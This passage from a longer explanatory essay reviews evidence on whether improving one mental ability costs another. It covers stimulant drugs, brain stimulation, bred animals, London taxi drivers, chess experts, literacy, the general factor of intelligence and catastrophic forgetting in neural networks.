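The theory concerns dopamine, which methylphenidate increases. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex can keep an item in mind by exciting one another and so staying active after it has gone. Durstewitz and Seamans (2008), in *The dual-state theory of prefrontal cortex dopamine function*, proposed that dopamine changes how easily this activity moves from one pattern to another. In their account, when dopamine acts mainly through D1 receptors, the patterns are stable and chance disturbances rarely disrupt them. When it acts mainly through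 D2 receptors, the patterns are less stable, which makes it easier to take in new items but also to lose old ones.

A rough model shows what this implies. Let $E$ be the depth of the hollow, and let a deliberate signal to update the memory reduce that depth by $s$ for a moment. The rates at which the item is lost by accident and replaced on purpose are then roughly proportional to

$$\text{accidental loss} = e^{-E}, \qquad \text{deliberate replacement} = e^{-(E - s)}.$$

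With $E = 3$ and $s = 2$, the rate of accidental loss is 0.050 and the rate of deliberate replacement is 0.368. A drug that deepens the hollow to $E = 4$ cuts accidental loss to 0.018 but also cuts deliberate replacement to 0.135. Changing the depth always multiplies both rates by the same factor, so no dose can improve stability without harming flexibility. But if the update signal also strengthens to $s = 3$, deliberate replacement returns to 0.368 while accidental loss stays at 0.018. The brain can therefore avoid the tradeoff if it can control the update signal as well as the depth.

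Many neuroscientists think that the striatum, a dopamine-rich structure deep in the brain, supplies such a signal. Fallon and colleagues found that methylphenidate affected both the striatum and the prefrontal cortex. They concluded that the drug works by raising dopamine in the striatum, which changes how the prefrontal cortex handles each type of trial. So the drug may alter both quantities in the model, though evidently in a way that impaired flexibility.

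In Manktelow and colleagues' own experiment, however, 15 people with brain injuries did better on a letter-matching task after 30 milligrams of methylphenidate than after a placebo, which they took on a separate visit. Letters appeared one at a time, and the patients had to decide whether each matched the letter two places earlier. This means dropping an old letter and taking in a new one every three seconds, so a drug that impairs updating ought to have made the task harder.

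The improvement was modest, and the gap between patients and healthy people narrowed but did not close. On placebo the patients scored significantly below 15 healthy people ($F = 4.43$, against a significance threshold of about 4.20), and on methylphenidate the difference was no longer significant ($F = 3.67$). Bringing injured people closer to normal is also treatment rather than enhancement, and a brain well below its frontier can improve on both sides of a trade-off. The patients who benefited most had middling placebo scores, whereas Manktelow and colleagues cite earlier work in healthy people in which those with the lowest working-memory capacity gained most. It seems that one can't assume low scorers will benefit without knowing why their scores are low.

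### Whether stability and flexibility have to trade off

Psychologists usually study this question by having people alternate between two simple tasks, without drugs. In one version, the volunteer sees a word and judges either whether it names something larger than a basketball or something alive. The switch cost is the extra time or errors when the task has just changed, and a small switch cost suggests flexibility. Interference is the extra difficulty when the two tasks call for different buttons, for example a left button for "small" and a right button for "alive". Little interference suggests stability, because the person is keeping the other task from affecting the current one.

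People can apparently become more flexible and more stable in the same stretch of trials. In *No need to choose*, Geddert and Egner (2022) separately varied how often the task changed and how often the two tasks called for different responses. People's switch costs fell when changes were common, interference fell when conflicts were common, and neither adjustment undid the other. If stability and flexibility were two ends of a single scale, anything that lowered the switch cost should have increased interference. Geddert and Egner pointed out that researchers had mostly assumed this trade-off without testing it.

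In the rough model, Geddert and Egner's volunteers would be adjusting the update signal as well as the depth. The result doesn't contradict Fallon and colleagues, since people who are learning what a situation requires may be able to adjust to the coming trials in a way that a drug can't. Geddert and Egner moved to a more qualified view in *Contextual control demands determine whether stability and flexibility trade off against each other* (2024), in which whether the trade-off appears depends on the demands of the situation.

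Rewards can produce a trade-off. In an experiment by the psychologist Senne Braem, some people earned more for doing well on trials where the task changed, and others earned more on trials where it stayed the same. Everyone then chose freely which task to do next. Those rewarded for switching switched more often, but they also suffered more interference. *Balancing Cognitive Flexibility and Stability* (Held, Goris and Braem, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment with 412 people, each of whom went through both kinds of reward, earning either ten points or one for a correct response. People again switched more after being rewarded more for switching, even though the free choices earned no rewards. When the researchers then reversed the rewards, people found the habit hard to unlearn.

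However, how often someone chooses to switch is a preference, and a person who rarely switches may still be able to do it well. Switch costs and interference come closer to measuring ability. On those measures, Held and colleagues found that people with a diagnosis of autism generally had less interference and larger switch costs, as the trade-off predicts. But this compares different people, and no intervention had made the autistic group more stable. Held and colleagues also acknowledge that low interference can come from better control of attention or a greater capacity to process information, neither of which has to reduce flexibility.

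The study also excluded 144 of the 695 people who completed the task because they switched on fewer than 20% of the free choices, which left too few switches to analyse. That is a good reason, but the exclusion removed many of the people at the most stable end of the scale being studied, and it is hard to say which way that pushed the results.

The evidence now suggests that the trade-off between stability and flexibility is common but avoidable. A treatment that changes one general setting, as a drug seems to, will probably increase stability but reduce flexibility. People who have a chance to learn when each is needed can avoid this trade-off.

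### More effort and worse answers

Fallon and colleagues' task takes seconds, but people who take stimulants to get through an essay or a spreadsheet care about harder problems, in which remembering an item is only a small part of the work. *So-called “smart” drugs increase cognitive effort but decrease its quality* (Greco, 2023) reports that a team studying three popular drugs expected them to improve performance by increasing motivation and effort.

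In *Not so smart?* (Bowman and colleagues, 2023), forty healthy volunteers took methylphenidate, modafinil, dextroamphetamine and a placebo on separate occasions and worked on knapsack problems. In these problems, people choose from items with different weights and values to pack the most valuable load within a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms, and the items are one of 6 kilograms worth 10 points and two of 5 kilograms worth 8 and 7 points. The 6-kilogram item has the highest value, both in total and per kilogram, but it leaves no room for either of the others. The best load is the two 5-kilogram items, for 15 points. With a dozen items, simple rules like "take the best first" often fail, and people have to search for a good combination.

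On the drugs, the volunteers spent longer on each problem and moved more items in and out of the bag. Their chance of finding the best load, about one in two, did not change significantly, but the average value of their loads fell. Each move achieved less, which Bowman and colleagues attribute to a more random search. People who did better than average on placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs, and vice versa. Regression to the mean would explain some of this, but it would only shrink the differences between people, and here they sometimes reversed.

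The drugs increased effort but raised no scores on these problems, so the result doesn't show a trade of one capability for another. Effort counts as a capability here only if it improves performance on something. The extra effort may explain why users believe the drugs help, since someone who has worked longer and more busily than usual might well assume that the work was better.

Reviews of simpler tests report mixed results. *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement* (Maslen, Faulmüller and Savulescu, 2014) describes a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies) in which methylphenidate improved long-term memory in healthy people but had no significant effect on attention, mood or executive functions such as planning. A separate review of more than fifty experiments on methylphenidate and amphetamine also found better learning, but only when people were tested more than an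 hour after studying. Modafinil clearly helped people who had missed sleep. In rested people, it improved performance on some tasks, had no effect on many others and occasionally did harm.

Experiments on donepezil, a dementia drug, show how little one can conclude from a single test. In one experiment, people who took it retained more of their training on complex aviation tasks, but in two others it temporarily impaired memory for events. The experiments tested different people, so we don't know whether the drug would have both effects on any one person. Reviewers cited by Maslen and colleagues call this mixture of limited improvement and occasional impairment "familiar" for such drugs. Trade-offs between functions would produce such a mixture, but so would many noisy tests of a weak drug.

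### How much the human experiments can detect

Small samples make both the losses and the absence of losses hard to trust. The 26 experiments on number skills that Lazzaro and colleagues reviewed had between 6 and 137 participants, with an average of 37. Suppose a treatment lowers an untargeted function by half a standard deviation, enough to move an average person to about the 31st percentile. An experiment with six treated people and six sham controls, about the size of the groups in the 2013 numeral experiment, would show a statistically significant loss only about 12% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 64 people in each group.

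Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they find. With six people per group, a difference has to reach about 1.3 standard deviations to count as significant. If the true effect is 0.5, any experiment that detects it must overstate it by a factor of more than two. This applies to both the gain and the loss in a published trade-off. Small experiments can miss real effects too, so when Cohen Kadosh and colleagues report that performance on ordinary digits was unaffected in 15 students, or that reversing the electrodes left learning unchanged, the safest reading is that there was no very large effect.

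Repeating the experiments would help, but Dylan Edwards, another speaker at the National Academies workshop, described few replications among an overwhelming number of published applications of brain stimulation. Combining the existing results doesn't produce a clear answer either. Santander and colleagues (2024) collected 721 effects of direct-current stimulation from 106 reports on healthy young adults and tried to predict from each experiment's design whether performance would rise or fall. The results varied greatly, and most design features gave no consistent advantage. Positive stimulation helped more than negative when they pooled all the tasks, but this difference was barely visible within particular kinds of task.

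Part of the trouble may be that the same current affects the same person differently on different days. In *Transcutaneous and transcranial electrical stimulation for enhancing military performance*, van der Groen, Rafique and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which three sessions of prefrontal stimulation produced changes in brain connectivity that were extremely inconsistent from session to session. The same measurements were fairly consistent under sham stimulation. If a treatment's effect is this unstable, there is little reason to expect its side effects to be stable.

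An earlier review of direct-current stimulation for military purposes found some benefit in 26 of 34 articles, but van der Groen and colleagues found mixed results in 11 newer studies that used military personnel or military tasks. Stimulation showed some promise for visual search and multitasking but had no reliable effect on vigilance. It is hard to test whether improving one function harms others when the improvement itself is in doubt.

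Drug experiments have more reliable effects, but most of them also last only a few hours. That is long enough for volunteers to report a headache or fail a memory test, but too short to show whether a better memory leaves a person with fewer children or a shorter life. To study those outcomes, researchers have to use animals, whose genes they can change and whose descendants they can count.

### Mice with a better memory

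*Genetic enhancement of learning and memory in mice* (Tang and colleagues, 1999) describes mice whose memory improved through a single receptor protein, NR2B. The protein forms part of a channel in a neuron's membrane. The channel opens only when a signal arrives while the receiving neuron is already active, so it detects when two events coincide. When it opens, it starts the changes that strengthen the connection between the two neurons. Channels with NR2B stay open longer than those with the version that largely replaces it in adulthood, which gives the neuron more time to connect the two events.

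Tang and colleagues made neurons in the forebrains of mice produce extra NR2B. The mice remembered objects for longer, learned more quickly to fear a place where they had received a shock, and did better at finding a hidden platform in a pool of water. They also lost the fear faster than ordinary mice when the shocks stopped. This last result matters for the dispute about stability and flexibility because the mice with stronger memories were also quicker to revise what they had learned.

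Two years later, Wei and colleagues (2001) reported a drawback in *Genetic enhancement of inflammatory pain by forebrain NR2B overexpression*. When they injected irritants into the animals' paws, the altered mice reacted more strongly to the lasting pain of inflammation, though their responses to brief pain were normal. Tang and colleagues replied with a letter, asking in its title whether smart mice feel more pain "or are they just better learners?" A mouse that licks its sore paw for longer may be in more pain, or it may have better learned that licking helps or that the paw is a problem.

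Researchers can't easily distinguish these explanations by behaviour alone, though the more pessimistic one is plausible because the same receptor takes part in chronic pain. If it is right, the change that improved the mice's memory also made them more sensitive to pain. That would harm their welfare, but no mental capability got worse. It would also be a good explanation for why wild mice don't already have the change.

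### Flies and fish bred for better learning

Breeding experiments come closer to the process in the evolutionary argument. Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, offered flies two kinds of fruit jelly, one containing bitter quinine. Later they offered both kinds without quinine and bred from the eggs laid on the jelly that had not been bitter. They varied which fruit was bitter, so that a fly couldn't succeed just by preferring one fruit. Within about 15 generations, the flies were clearly better learners.

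Their larvae, however, were worse at competing for food. In *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003), Mery and Kawecki raised larvae from these populations alongside a standard competing strain. When food was scarce, fewer larvae survived from these populations than from unselected ones. They had this disadvantage whether or not they ever had anything to learn. Using the ability also reduced survival. In *A cost of long-term memory in Drosophila* (2005), the same researchers trained flies to form lasting memories and then deprived them of food and water. These flies died sooner, whereas training that produced less durable memories had no detectable effect.

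Burger and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies bred for learning lived about 15% less long than unselected ones. They also found that flies other researchers had bred for long life learned about 40% less well when young. Because selection for either trait worsened the other, the link is harder to dismiss as an accident of breeding, such as a harmful gene spreading by chance in the good learners.

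Guppies show a similar trade-off. In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, Kotrschal and colleagues (2013) bred guppies from parents with large or small brains for their body size. After two generations, the two groups differed in brain size by about 9%, and the large-brained females did better at a task that involved telling different numbers of symbols apart. The large-brained fish also had smaller guts and fewer offspring. The smaller guts match a theory that the brain and gut, which both use a lot of energy, compete for a limited supply. In a later experiment, thousands of the fish were put into artificial streams with predators, and the large-brained females survived better than the small-brained ones. Whether a larger brain was a net benefit would then depend on how many predators there were, much as the drawback of the brain's high energy use in people depends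 on the food supply.

The researchers found that these experiments harmed survival, lifespan, digestion and fertility. The results are reassuring if the only question is whether better learning makes some other mental function worse. Buechel and colleagues (2018), in *Brain size affects performance in a reversal-learning test*, taught guppies that one colour led to food and then switched the colours. Large-brained females were no better or worse than small-brained females at the first lesson, but they adapted more quickly to the change.

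But the breeders were looking for costs to fitness, and they gave the animals few tests of other mental functions. A natural variation in fruit flies suggests that an advantage in one mental function can come with a loss in another. Mery, Belay and colleagues (2007), in *Natural polymorphism affecting learning and memory in Drosophila*, compared two common versions of a gene called *foraging*. Flies with the version that makes larvae roam more widely for food had better short-term memory but worse long-term memory than flies with the other version. Both versions persist in the wild, as one would expect if neither kind of memory is always more useful.

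## Studies of experts, readers and differences between people

Flies with different versions of the *foraging* gene differ from birth, but people learn most of their capabilities, sometimes over many years. Thousands of hours of practice probably change a person far more than a few days of weak electrical brain stimulation, so any trade-offs should be easier to see. However, nobody assigns people at random to become taxi drivers, chess masters or readers, so these groups may have differed from other people before they began learning.

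### London taxi drivers

London taxi drivers have to memorize about 25,000 streets and thousands of places of interest to get a licence. *Navigation-related structural change in the hippocampi of taxi drivers* (Maguire, Gadian and colleagues, 2000) used brain scans to compare licensed drivers with people who did not drive taxis. It focused on the hippocampus, a structure deep in each half of the brain that supports memory and navigation. The back of the hippocampus was larger in the taxi drivers, and a region nearer the front was smaller. Both differences were greater in those who had driven a taxi for longer.

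Stress or driving all day might have the same effect. Maguire, Woollett and Spiers therefore compared taxi drivers with bus drivers, who had similar driving experience and stress levels but followed fixed routes, in *London taxi drivers and bus drivers* (2006). The taxi drivers again had more grey matter (the tissue that contains most of the neurons' cell bodies) towards the back of the hippocampus and less at the front. They were also worse than the bus drivers at learning new visual and spatial information.

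In *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory*, Woollett and Maguire (2009) measured this apparent loss more thoroughly. They gave a long series of tests to 20 taxi drivers and 20 other men of similar age and IQ. The table shows some of the average scores.

| Test | Taxi drivers | Other men |
|---|---|---|
| Judging which of two London landmarks is nearer a third (out of 10) | 8.9 | 7.7 |
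| Redrawing a complex figure after 30 minutes (out of 36) | 19.7 | 24.9 |
| Attempts needed to learn the positions of 16 objects | 4.0 | 2.95 |
| Objects put back correctly after 30 minutes (out of 16) | 9.4 | 10.85 |
| Recalling pairs of words (scaled score) | 10.85 | 12.8 |
| Recalling short stories after a delay (percentile) | 68.7 | 69.1 |
| Recognizing faces seen earlier (scaled score) | 10.3 | 10.8 |

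The drivers had trouble linking new items, such as an object and a place or two words. They did about as well as the other men at remembering stories and recognizing single items. The two groups also did not differ reliably in attention, working memory or reasoning, so any loss caused by learning the streets was narrow.

But people with this pattern of strengths and weaknesses might be more likely to become taxi drivers. To find out, *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes* (Woollett and Maguire, 2011) tested 79 trainees at the start of their training and 31 men who were not training. The trainees who would later qualify did not differ measurably from the others in memory or brain structure at that point. Three to four years later, the back of the hippocampus had grown in every trainee who qualified and returned for testing. The scans showed no significant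 change in the trainees who failed or in the men who never trained. The qualified drivers were now worse than the untrained men at redrawing a complex figure from memory after 30 minutes.

Woollett and Maguire followed the same people over time and found that the difference appeared only after the training. A single comparison between drivers and other men can't distinguish an effect of training from a difference that was there all along. The study still wasn't an experiment, because the trainees decided for themselves how hard to study. Those who qualified had studied for about 35 hours a week, and those who failed for about 17. Woollett and Maguire acknowledge that the successful trainees may also have had a genetic predisposition to this kind of brain change. The failed trainees' recall of the figure was not significantly worse than that of the untrained men, but there were only 20 failed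 trainees, so this is weak evidence that they had lost nothing.

The results also differed between figures. In 2009 Woollett and Maguire tested drivers on two figures, and the drivers were significantly worse at only one. On the other, the Taylor figure, they scored three points lower, which could have been chance. The researchers suggested that the drivers had remembered the Taylor figure by describing it in words. But in 2011 the newly qualified drivers were worse at recalling the Taylor figure. Perhaps the loss affects both figures and a sample of 20 was too small to detect it reliably.

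The loss may not come from a competition for space, in which the back of the hippocampus grows at the expense of the front. The front had not measurably shrunk in the new drivers, even though their recall was already worse. In the 2009 study, the drivers' scores on the tests they did badly on were unrelated to their grey matter or their years of driving. Woollett and Maguire suggest that the scanner may have missed early changes, and that storing so many streets might push the connections in the hippocampus close to their limit. An experienced driver would then resemble the saturated language model that could learn Spanish only by losing English, but nobody has measured how full a hippocampus is. Its size is a poor guide too. In *London taxi drivers*, Griesbauer, Manley and colleagues (2021) note that several studies of other people have linked hippocampal structure to navigation, while two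 larger recent ones found no link.

Taxi drivers can also be better than other people at learning the layout of a new place. For *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments* (2010), Woollett and Maguire showed 20 drivers and 18 other men a film of two overlapping routes through an Irish town that none of them knew. The drivers were better at putting landmarks in the order they would pass them. Their sketch maps contained about nine of the town's 16 road segments, compared with just over five for the other men.

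The same drivers then watched a series of photographs of a walk through London, in which the researchers had replaced some streets with streets from Bath. The researchers told them that part of the area had been rebuilt. The drivers drew 57% of the road segments in the Irish town but only 34% of those in the invented part of London. On average, they included just one of the three main junctions joining the new streets to the old. One explained, "I couldn't link the old with the new." Several recalled similar trouble when the Canary Wharf district opened.

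The drivers' expertise seems to have produced both transfer and interference. The interference was the reverse of catastrophic forgetting, because old knowledge hindered new learning while the drivers' memory of the existing streets stayed good. The evidence for interference is weaker than the evidence for transfer. The London test had no comparison group, because other men did not know the city well enough, and it used photographs, while the test on the Irish town used film.

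Other navigators may not have the same problem. *Orienteering combines vigorous-intensity exercise with navigation to improve human cognition* (2024) describes earlier research in which expert orienteers, who race across country with a map, reported better spatial memory than other people and no worse memory for events. But self-reports are less reliable than tests, and these didn't cover linking new items together, the skill the taxi drivers found hardest.

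### When experts miss a better solution

Experts could also lose flexibility within their own field. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out quantities of water using jugs of different sizes. The first five problems all had the same long solution. The next two could also be solved by a much shorter method, but more than 80% of people kept using the long one. Luchins then set a problem that only the short method could solve, and 64% of people failed it. Only 5% of people who had skipped the first five problems failed. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

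Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of Experts*, studied chess players because a few minutes of practice with water-jug problems doesn't produce expertise. They used positions with two solutions, one familiar and the other better but less familiar. Many strong players chose the familiar solution and missed the better one. Seeing the familiar solution reduced their performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker, roughly the gap between an average person and the best in 740. Other strong players found the better solution in a version without the familiar one, so it wasn't too difficult for them.

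The players' eye movements suggest how this happens. In one position, the familiar solution won in five moves and the better one in three. The players found the familiar solution and said they were looking for something faster, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the solution they already had. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, concluded that a first idea directs attention towards information that fits it, without the player noticing.

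This shows that a familiar idea can hide a better one, but not that expertise makes people less flexible. That would require experts to do worse than weaker players on the same problem, whereas the stronger players in the 2008 study were less susceptible to the effect. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, gave four such positions to 17 experts and 17 novices. In the first, the familiar move was good but not the best, and eight people in each group chose it. In the other three, it was a blunder, and some novices but no experts played it. A familiar move seems to mislead experts only when it is good enough to be worth playing.

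Management researchers have debated the same question. In *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility* (2010), Erik Dane describes research suggesting that people lose flexibility as they gain expertise. Dane calls the underlying problem cognitive entrenchment, meaning that an expert's way of organizing knowledge becomes very stable. Dane argues that entrenchment also depends on the expert's working environment and focus of attention, so experts can avoid becoming rigid. The chess results fit this view better than they fit a simple trade-off.

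There is some evidence of losses on tasks just outside an expert's field. When experimenters made deep changes to the rules of bridge, experts had more trouble adapting than novices but still played better. Waitresses and bartenders were less accurate than other people at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse on a word-association puzzle when their knowledge suggested a wrong answer.

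Bilalić and colleagues object that these people were not experts in the tasks they were given. This is a fair objection to the claim that experts are inflexible in their own field. But a bartender's poor judgement of water levels would still be part of a trade-off if the job had caused it, though comparing bartenders with other people can't show that it did. The baseball result is also limited, because the puzzles were designed to mislead people who know baseball.

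### Reading and faces

Most adults have practised reading for far longer than any taxi driver has studied London. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, as Ventura (2014) notes in *Let's face it*, which is too recent for evolution to have produced a brain area for it. Readers nevertheless develop an area on the underside of the left half of the brain that responds strongly to written words. According to neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's neuronal recycling hypothesis, reading takes over tissue that would otherwise process faces or objects. *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* (2024) describes this competition for tissue as the core of the hypothesis. A simple version of the hypothesis would predict that people who learn to read get worse at recognizing faces.

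Learning to read does seem to weaken the word area's response to faces, as predicted. Dehaene and colleagues (2010) found that the area responds less to faces in adults who can read than in adults who can't. Its response to faces also declines in young children as they learn their letters, according to *Literacy acquisition facilitates inversion effects for faces* (2023). But people could still recognize faces just as well as before, because another area may take over face processing. *Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex* (2025) sets out a theory in which words compete with faces mainly in the left half of the brain, close to the language areas, and this pushes face processing towards the right half.

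Tests of people's abilities give little support to the idea that learning to read weakens other visual skills. Turning a face upside down makes it much harder to recognize, probably because people rely on the relations between its features. *Literacy acquisition facilitates inversion effects for faces* reports that this effect is stronger in literate adults than in illiterate ones, which suggests that readers make more use of those relations, and that would be a benefit of learning to read. But the effect is the difference between scores for upright and upside-down faces, so it would also be larger if readers were simply worse with upside-down ones. The editorial *The impact of learning to read on visual processing* (2015) describes another study, which followed a large number of children as they developed and found that learning to read had no effect on general tests of visual skill. Such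 broad tests might have missed a small loss specific to faces.

Mirror images provide a more convincing example of a loss. People who can't read tend to treat an image and its mirror image as equivalent, but readers have to distinguish them to tell "b" from "d". In *A cultural side effect*, Kolinsky and Fernandes (2014) showed pairs of pictures to illiterate adults, adults who had learned to read late and adults who had learned as children. They asked participants to answer "same" whenever both pictures showed the same object, even if one was reversed or rotated. They concluded that learning to read interferes with recognizing that familiar objects are the same.

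The editorial suggests that reading may affect only the visual abilities that conflict with it. Similarly, in the network with two weights, the tasks conflicted over only one weight. People must notice when a letter is reversed in order to read, but they must ignore reversals in the picture task. Recognizing a face doesn't conflict with reading in this way, even if faces and words compete for the same brain tissue.

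### Abilities that improve after a loss

If functions compete for brain tissue, losing one should leave more room for the others. The best example is blindness. Colzato, Beste and Hommel (2022), in *Focusing on cognitive potential as the bright side of mental atypicality*, cite studies in which blind people were better than sighted people at distinguishing fine textures by touch and at telling musical pitches apart. Brain areas that normally process vision responded to touch, and stimulating them magnetically produced sensations of touch. This is good evidence that one function can take over tissue from another. It's harder to say how much of the improvement comes from the extra tissue, since blind people also get much more practice using touch and hearing.

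Savants seem to offer a more dramatic example. A savant is someone who has a developmental disability or brain injury and one outstanding skill, such as naming the day of the week for any date. Perhaps the disability freed capacity for the skill, or the skill developed at the expense of other abilities. But the same underlying condition could cause both, or an intense interest could lead to years of practice. Doctors are also more likely to write about a disabled person with an astonishing skill than about one without, so published cases make the two seem more closely connected than they are. We can't tell from case reports which of these explanations is right, or whether the disability and the skill occur together by chance. Colzato, Beste and Hommel claim only that, more generally, a weakness in one function may allow another to improve.

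### Why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others

The strongest evidence against a general trade-off comes from ordinary test scores. People with large vocabularies tend to be good at arithmetic, whereas a general trade-off would tend to make them poor at it. Psychologists have found for over a century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on many others.

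A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It ranges from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (they rise together exactly). The correlations below are invented, but all are positive, as they usually are in real data.

| Invented correlations | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Memory | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
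| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Memory | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Speed | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

One number per test reproduces the whole table: 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for memory and 0.5 for speed. The correlation between any two tests is the product of their numbers, so vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. These numbers, called loadings, measure how strongly each test is related to a single dimension, the general factor. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the differences in people's scores that the factor accounts for, which is 64% for vocabulary and 25% for speed. Real tables fit less neatly, but one factor usually accounts for much of the correlation between tests, as it does for language models' benchmark scores.

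The general factor rules out a world in which everyone has the same total ability and people differ only in how they divide it. But people may also differ in their totals, because of health, schooling or anything else that helps with many tasks at once. Let $T$ be a person's total, and let $d$ be the amount by which that person favours verbal over spatial ability:

$$\text{verbal} = \frac{T}{2} + d, \qquad \text{spatial} = \frac{T}{2} - d.$$

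The table shows four invented people. In the last two columns, practising with words has raised each person's verbal ability by ten points and lowered their spatial ability by ten.

| Person | Total | Verbal before | Spatial before | Verbal after | Spatial after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 44 | 36 | 54 | 26 |
| Ben | 100 | 46 | 54 | 56 | 44 |
| Cara | 120 | 56 | 64 | 66 | 54 |
| Dan | 140 | 74 | 66 | 84 | 56 |

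Every point of verbal ability that these people gained cost them a point of spatial ability, which is as strict a trade-off as there could be. Yet the correlation between verbal and spatial scores was 0.77 before they practised and is still 0.77 afterwards. Dan does better than Ana at both because his total is larger. If $T$ and $d$ are unrelated, as they are here, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T/2) - \operatorname{Var}(d)}{\operatorname{Var}(T/2) + \operatorname{Var}(d)},$$

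where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely a quantity varies between people. In the example it is 125 for $T/2$ and 16 for $d$, which gives $109/141 = 0.77$. The correlation is positive whenever half the total varies more than the way people divide it. If all four people had the same total, the correlation would be −1.

Differences in overall ability can therefore hide a trade-off in any comparison between groups. If the taxi drivers had been more able overall than the other men, they might have scored as well on the complex figure test despite a real loss. Woollett and Maguire reduced this problem by choosing groups with similar IQs.

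The example shows only that trade-offs could exist alongside a general factor. Measuring the same people repeatedly would be a better test. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (2020), 101 young adults performed nine mental tasks on 100 occasions over six months. The general factor was much less prominent in the changes in each person's scores over time than in the differences between people, and the pattern of correlations varied from one person to another. So correlations between abilities across a population are a poor guide to how those abilities vary together in an individual.

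But the weaker relationship was still positive, and the problem with totals also applies to daily variation. Someone who slept badly may do worse on all nine tasks that day, so the scores would rise and fall together even if the person were dividing a fixed amount of attention between them. The study also didn't try to improve one ability while leaving the rest alone, which would take an intervention such as training people on one task and then retesting them on another they had already learned.

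## People and neural networks given the same learning task

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes this kind of test, which the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen ran on a small neural network in 1989. The network first trained on 17 sums that involve adding one, such as 4 + 1, until it got them all right. It then trained on 17 sums that involve adding two. Its score on the old sums fell to 20% within five rounds of the new training, 1% after ten rounds, and zero after 15.

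People forget more gradually than neural networks do. In 1959 Barnes and Underwood had people learn pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal", and then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. They gradually forgot the first adjectives as they learned the second set. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, it again forgot catastrophically.

This comparison is a little unfair because the network had no training before the experiment, while the people had used words all their lives. In work by McRae and Hetherington that French cites, catastrophic forgetting disappeared if the network had first trained on random examples of the same kind of material, provided the material was highly regular. A network that scores zero can also retain some of what it learned. Networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly,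 though later researchers found cases where they couldn't.

Some animals may forget just as completely. In one experiment, rats learned to press a lever for food that arrived after 40 seconds. The experimenters changed the delay to 8 seconds and later changed it back. The rats adjusted to the 40-second delay no faster than they had the first time. Rats that had practised both delays in the same period could switch between them quickly.

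According to French, networks forget old items because new ones use many of the same units and weights. He reduced this forgetting by training networks to activate only a few units for each item, but these networks were worse at applying what they had learned to new examples.

### A fast memory and a slow one

Damage to the hippocampus disrupts recent memories but spares old ones. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, propose that this happens because the brain has two memory stores. The hippocampus records a new event quickly and then reactivates the memory many times in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Each time, the connections in the neocortex change slightly. After enough repetitions, the neocortex can hold the memory without the hippocampus.

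A simple model shows why one store might not be enough. Suppose a learner keeps a running estimate $m$ of some quantity and updates it after each new observation $x$:

$$m \leftarrow m + \eta\,(x - m).$$

If the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.5, a new observation makes up half of the estimate at first, but only 0.05% after ten more observations. If $\eta$ is 0.01, it makes up 1% at first and still 0.9% after ten more. The fast learner can therefore pick up a single event but soon loses it, while the slow learner finds what many events have in common but can't learn much from any one of them. A brain with both can record an event at once and learn from it gradually.

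The slow store also needs protection from long runs of similar experiences. McClelland and Goddard, in *Considerations arising from a complementary learning systems perspective on hippocampus and neocortex*, describe the hippocampus as replaying stored episodes to the neocortex between new experiences, so the neocortex trains on a mixture of old and new even if the new experiences cover one thing at a time. Machine-learning researchers borrowed the idea for networks that play video games. Replay also stopped the forgetting in Marek and colleagues' tiny language model.

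The theory fits the effects of brain damage well. It is less clear why the rats lost the 40-second delay, since rats have a hippocampus too.

### Learning tasks in blocks or mixed together

Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, found that people learned two tasks better when they practised them one after the other than when they mixed them, the opposite of what we would expect if mixing protects old knowledge. About 200 adults saw pictures of trees and had to learn by trial and error which ones would grow in each of two gardens. In one garden only the number of leaves mattered, and in the other only the number of branches. Some people practised one garden for 200 trials and then the other for 200. Others switched more often or saw the gardens in random order. Everyone then took a test without feedback, with new trees and the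 gardens in random order.

The people who trained in two long blocks did best. A typical member of this group scored higher than roughly 68% of the randomly mixed group. The blocked group did better even on trials where the garden had just changed, although its training included only one such change. People in the mixed group were more likely to apply the same compromise rule to both gardens, combining leaves and branches.

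Standard image-recognition networks showed the reverse pattern. They soon mastered both gardens with mixed training, but with blocked training their performance on the earlier garden fell to chance after each switch. Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues then gave a network prior experience of trees by first training another network to compress and reconstruct unlabelled pictures of them. This reduced forgetting but did not eliminate it.

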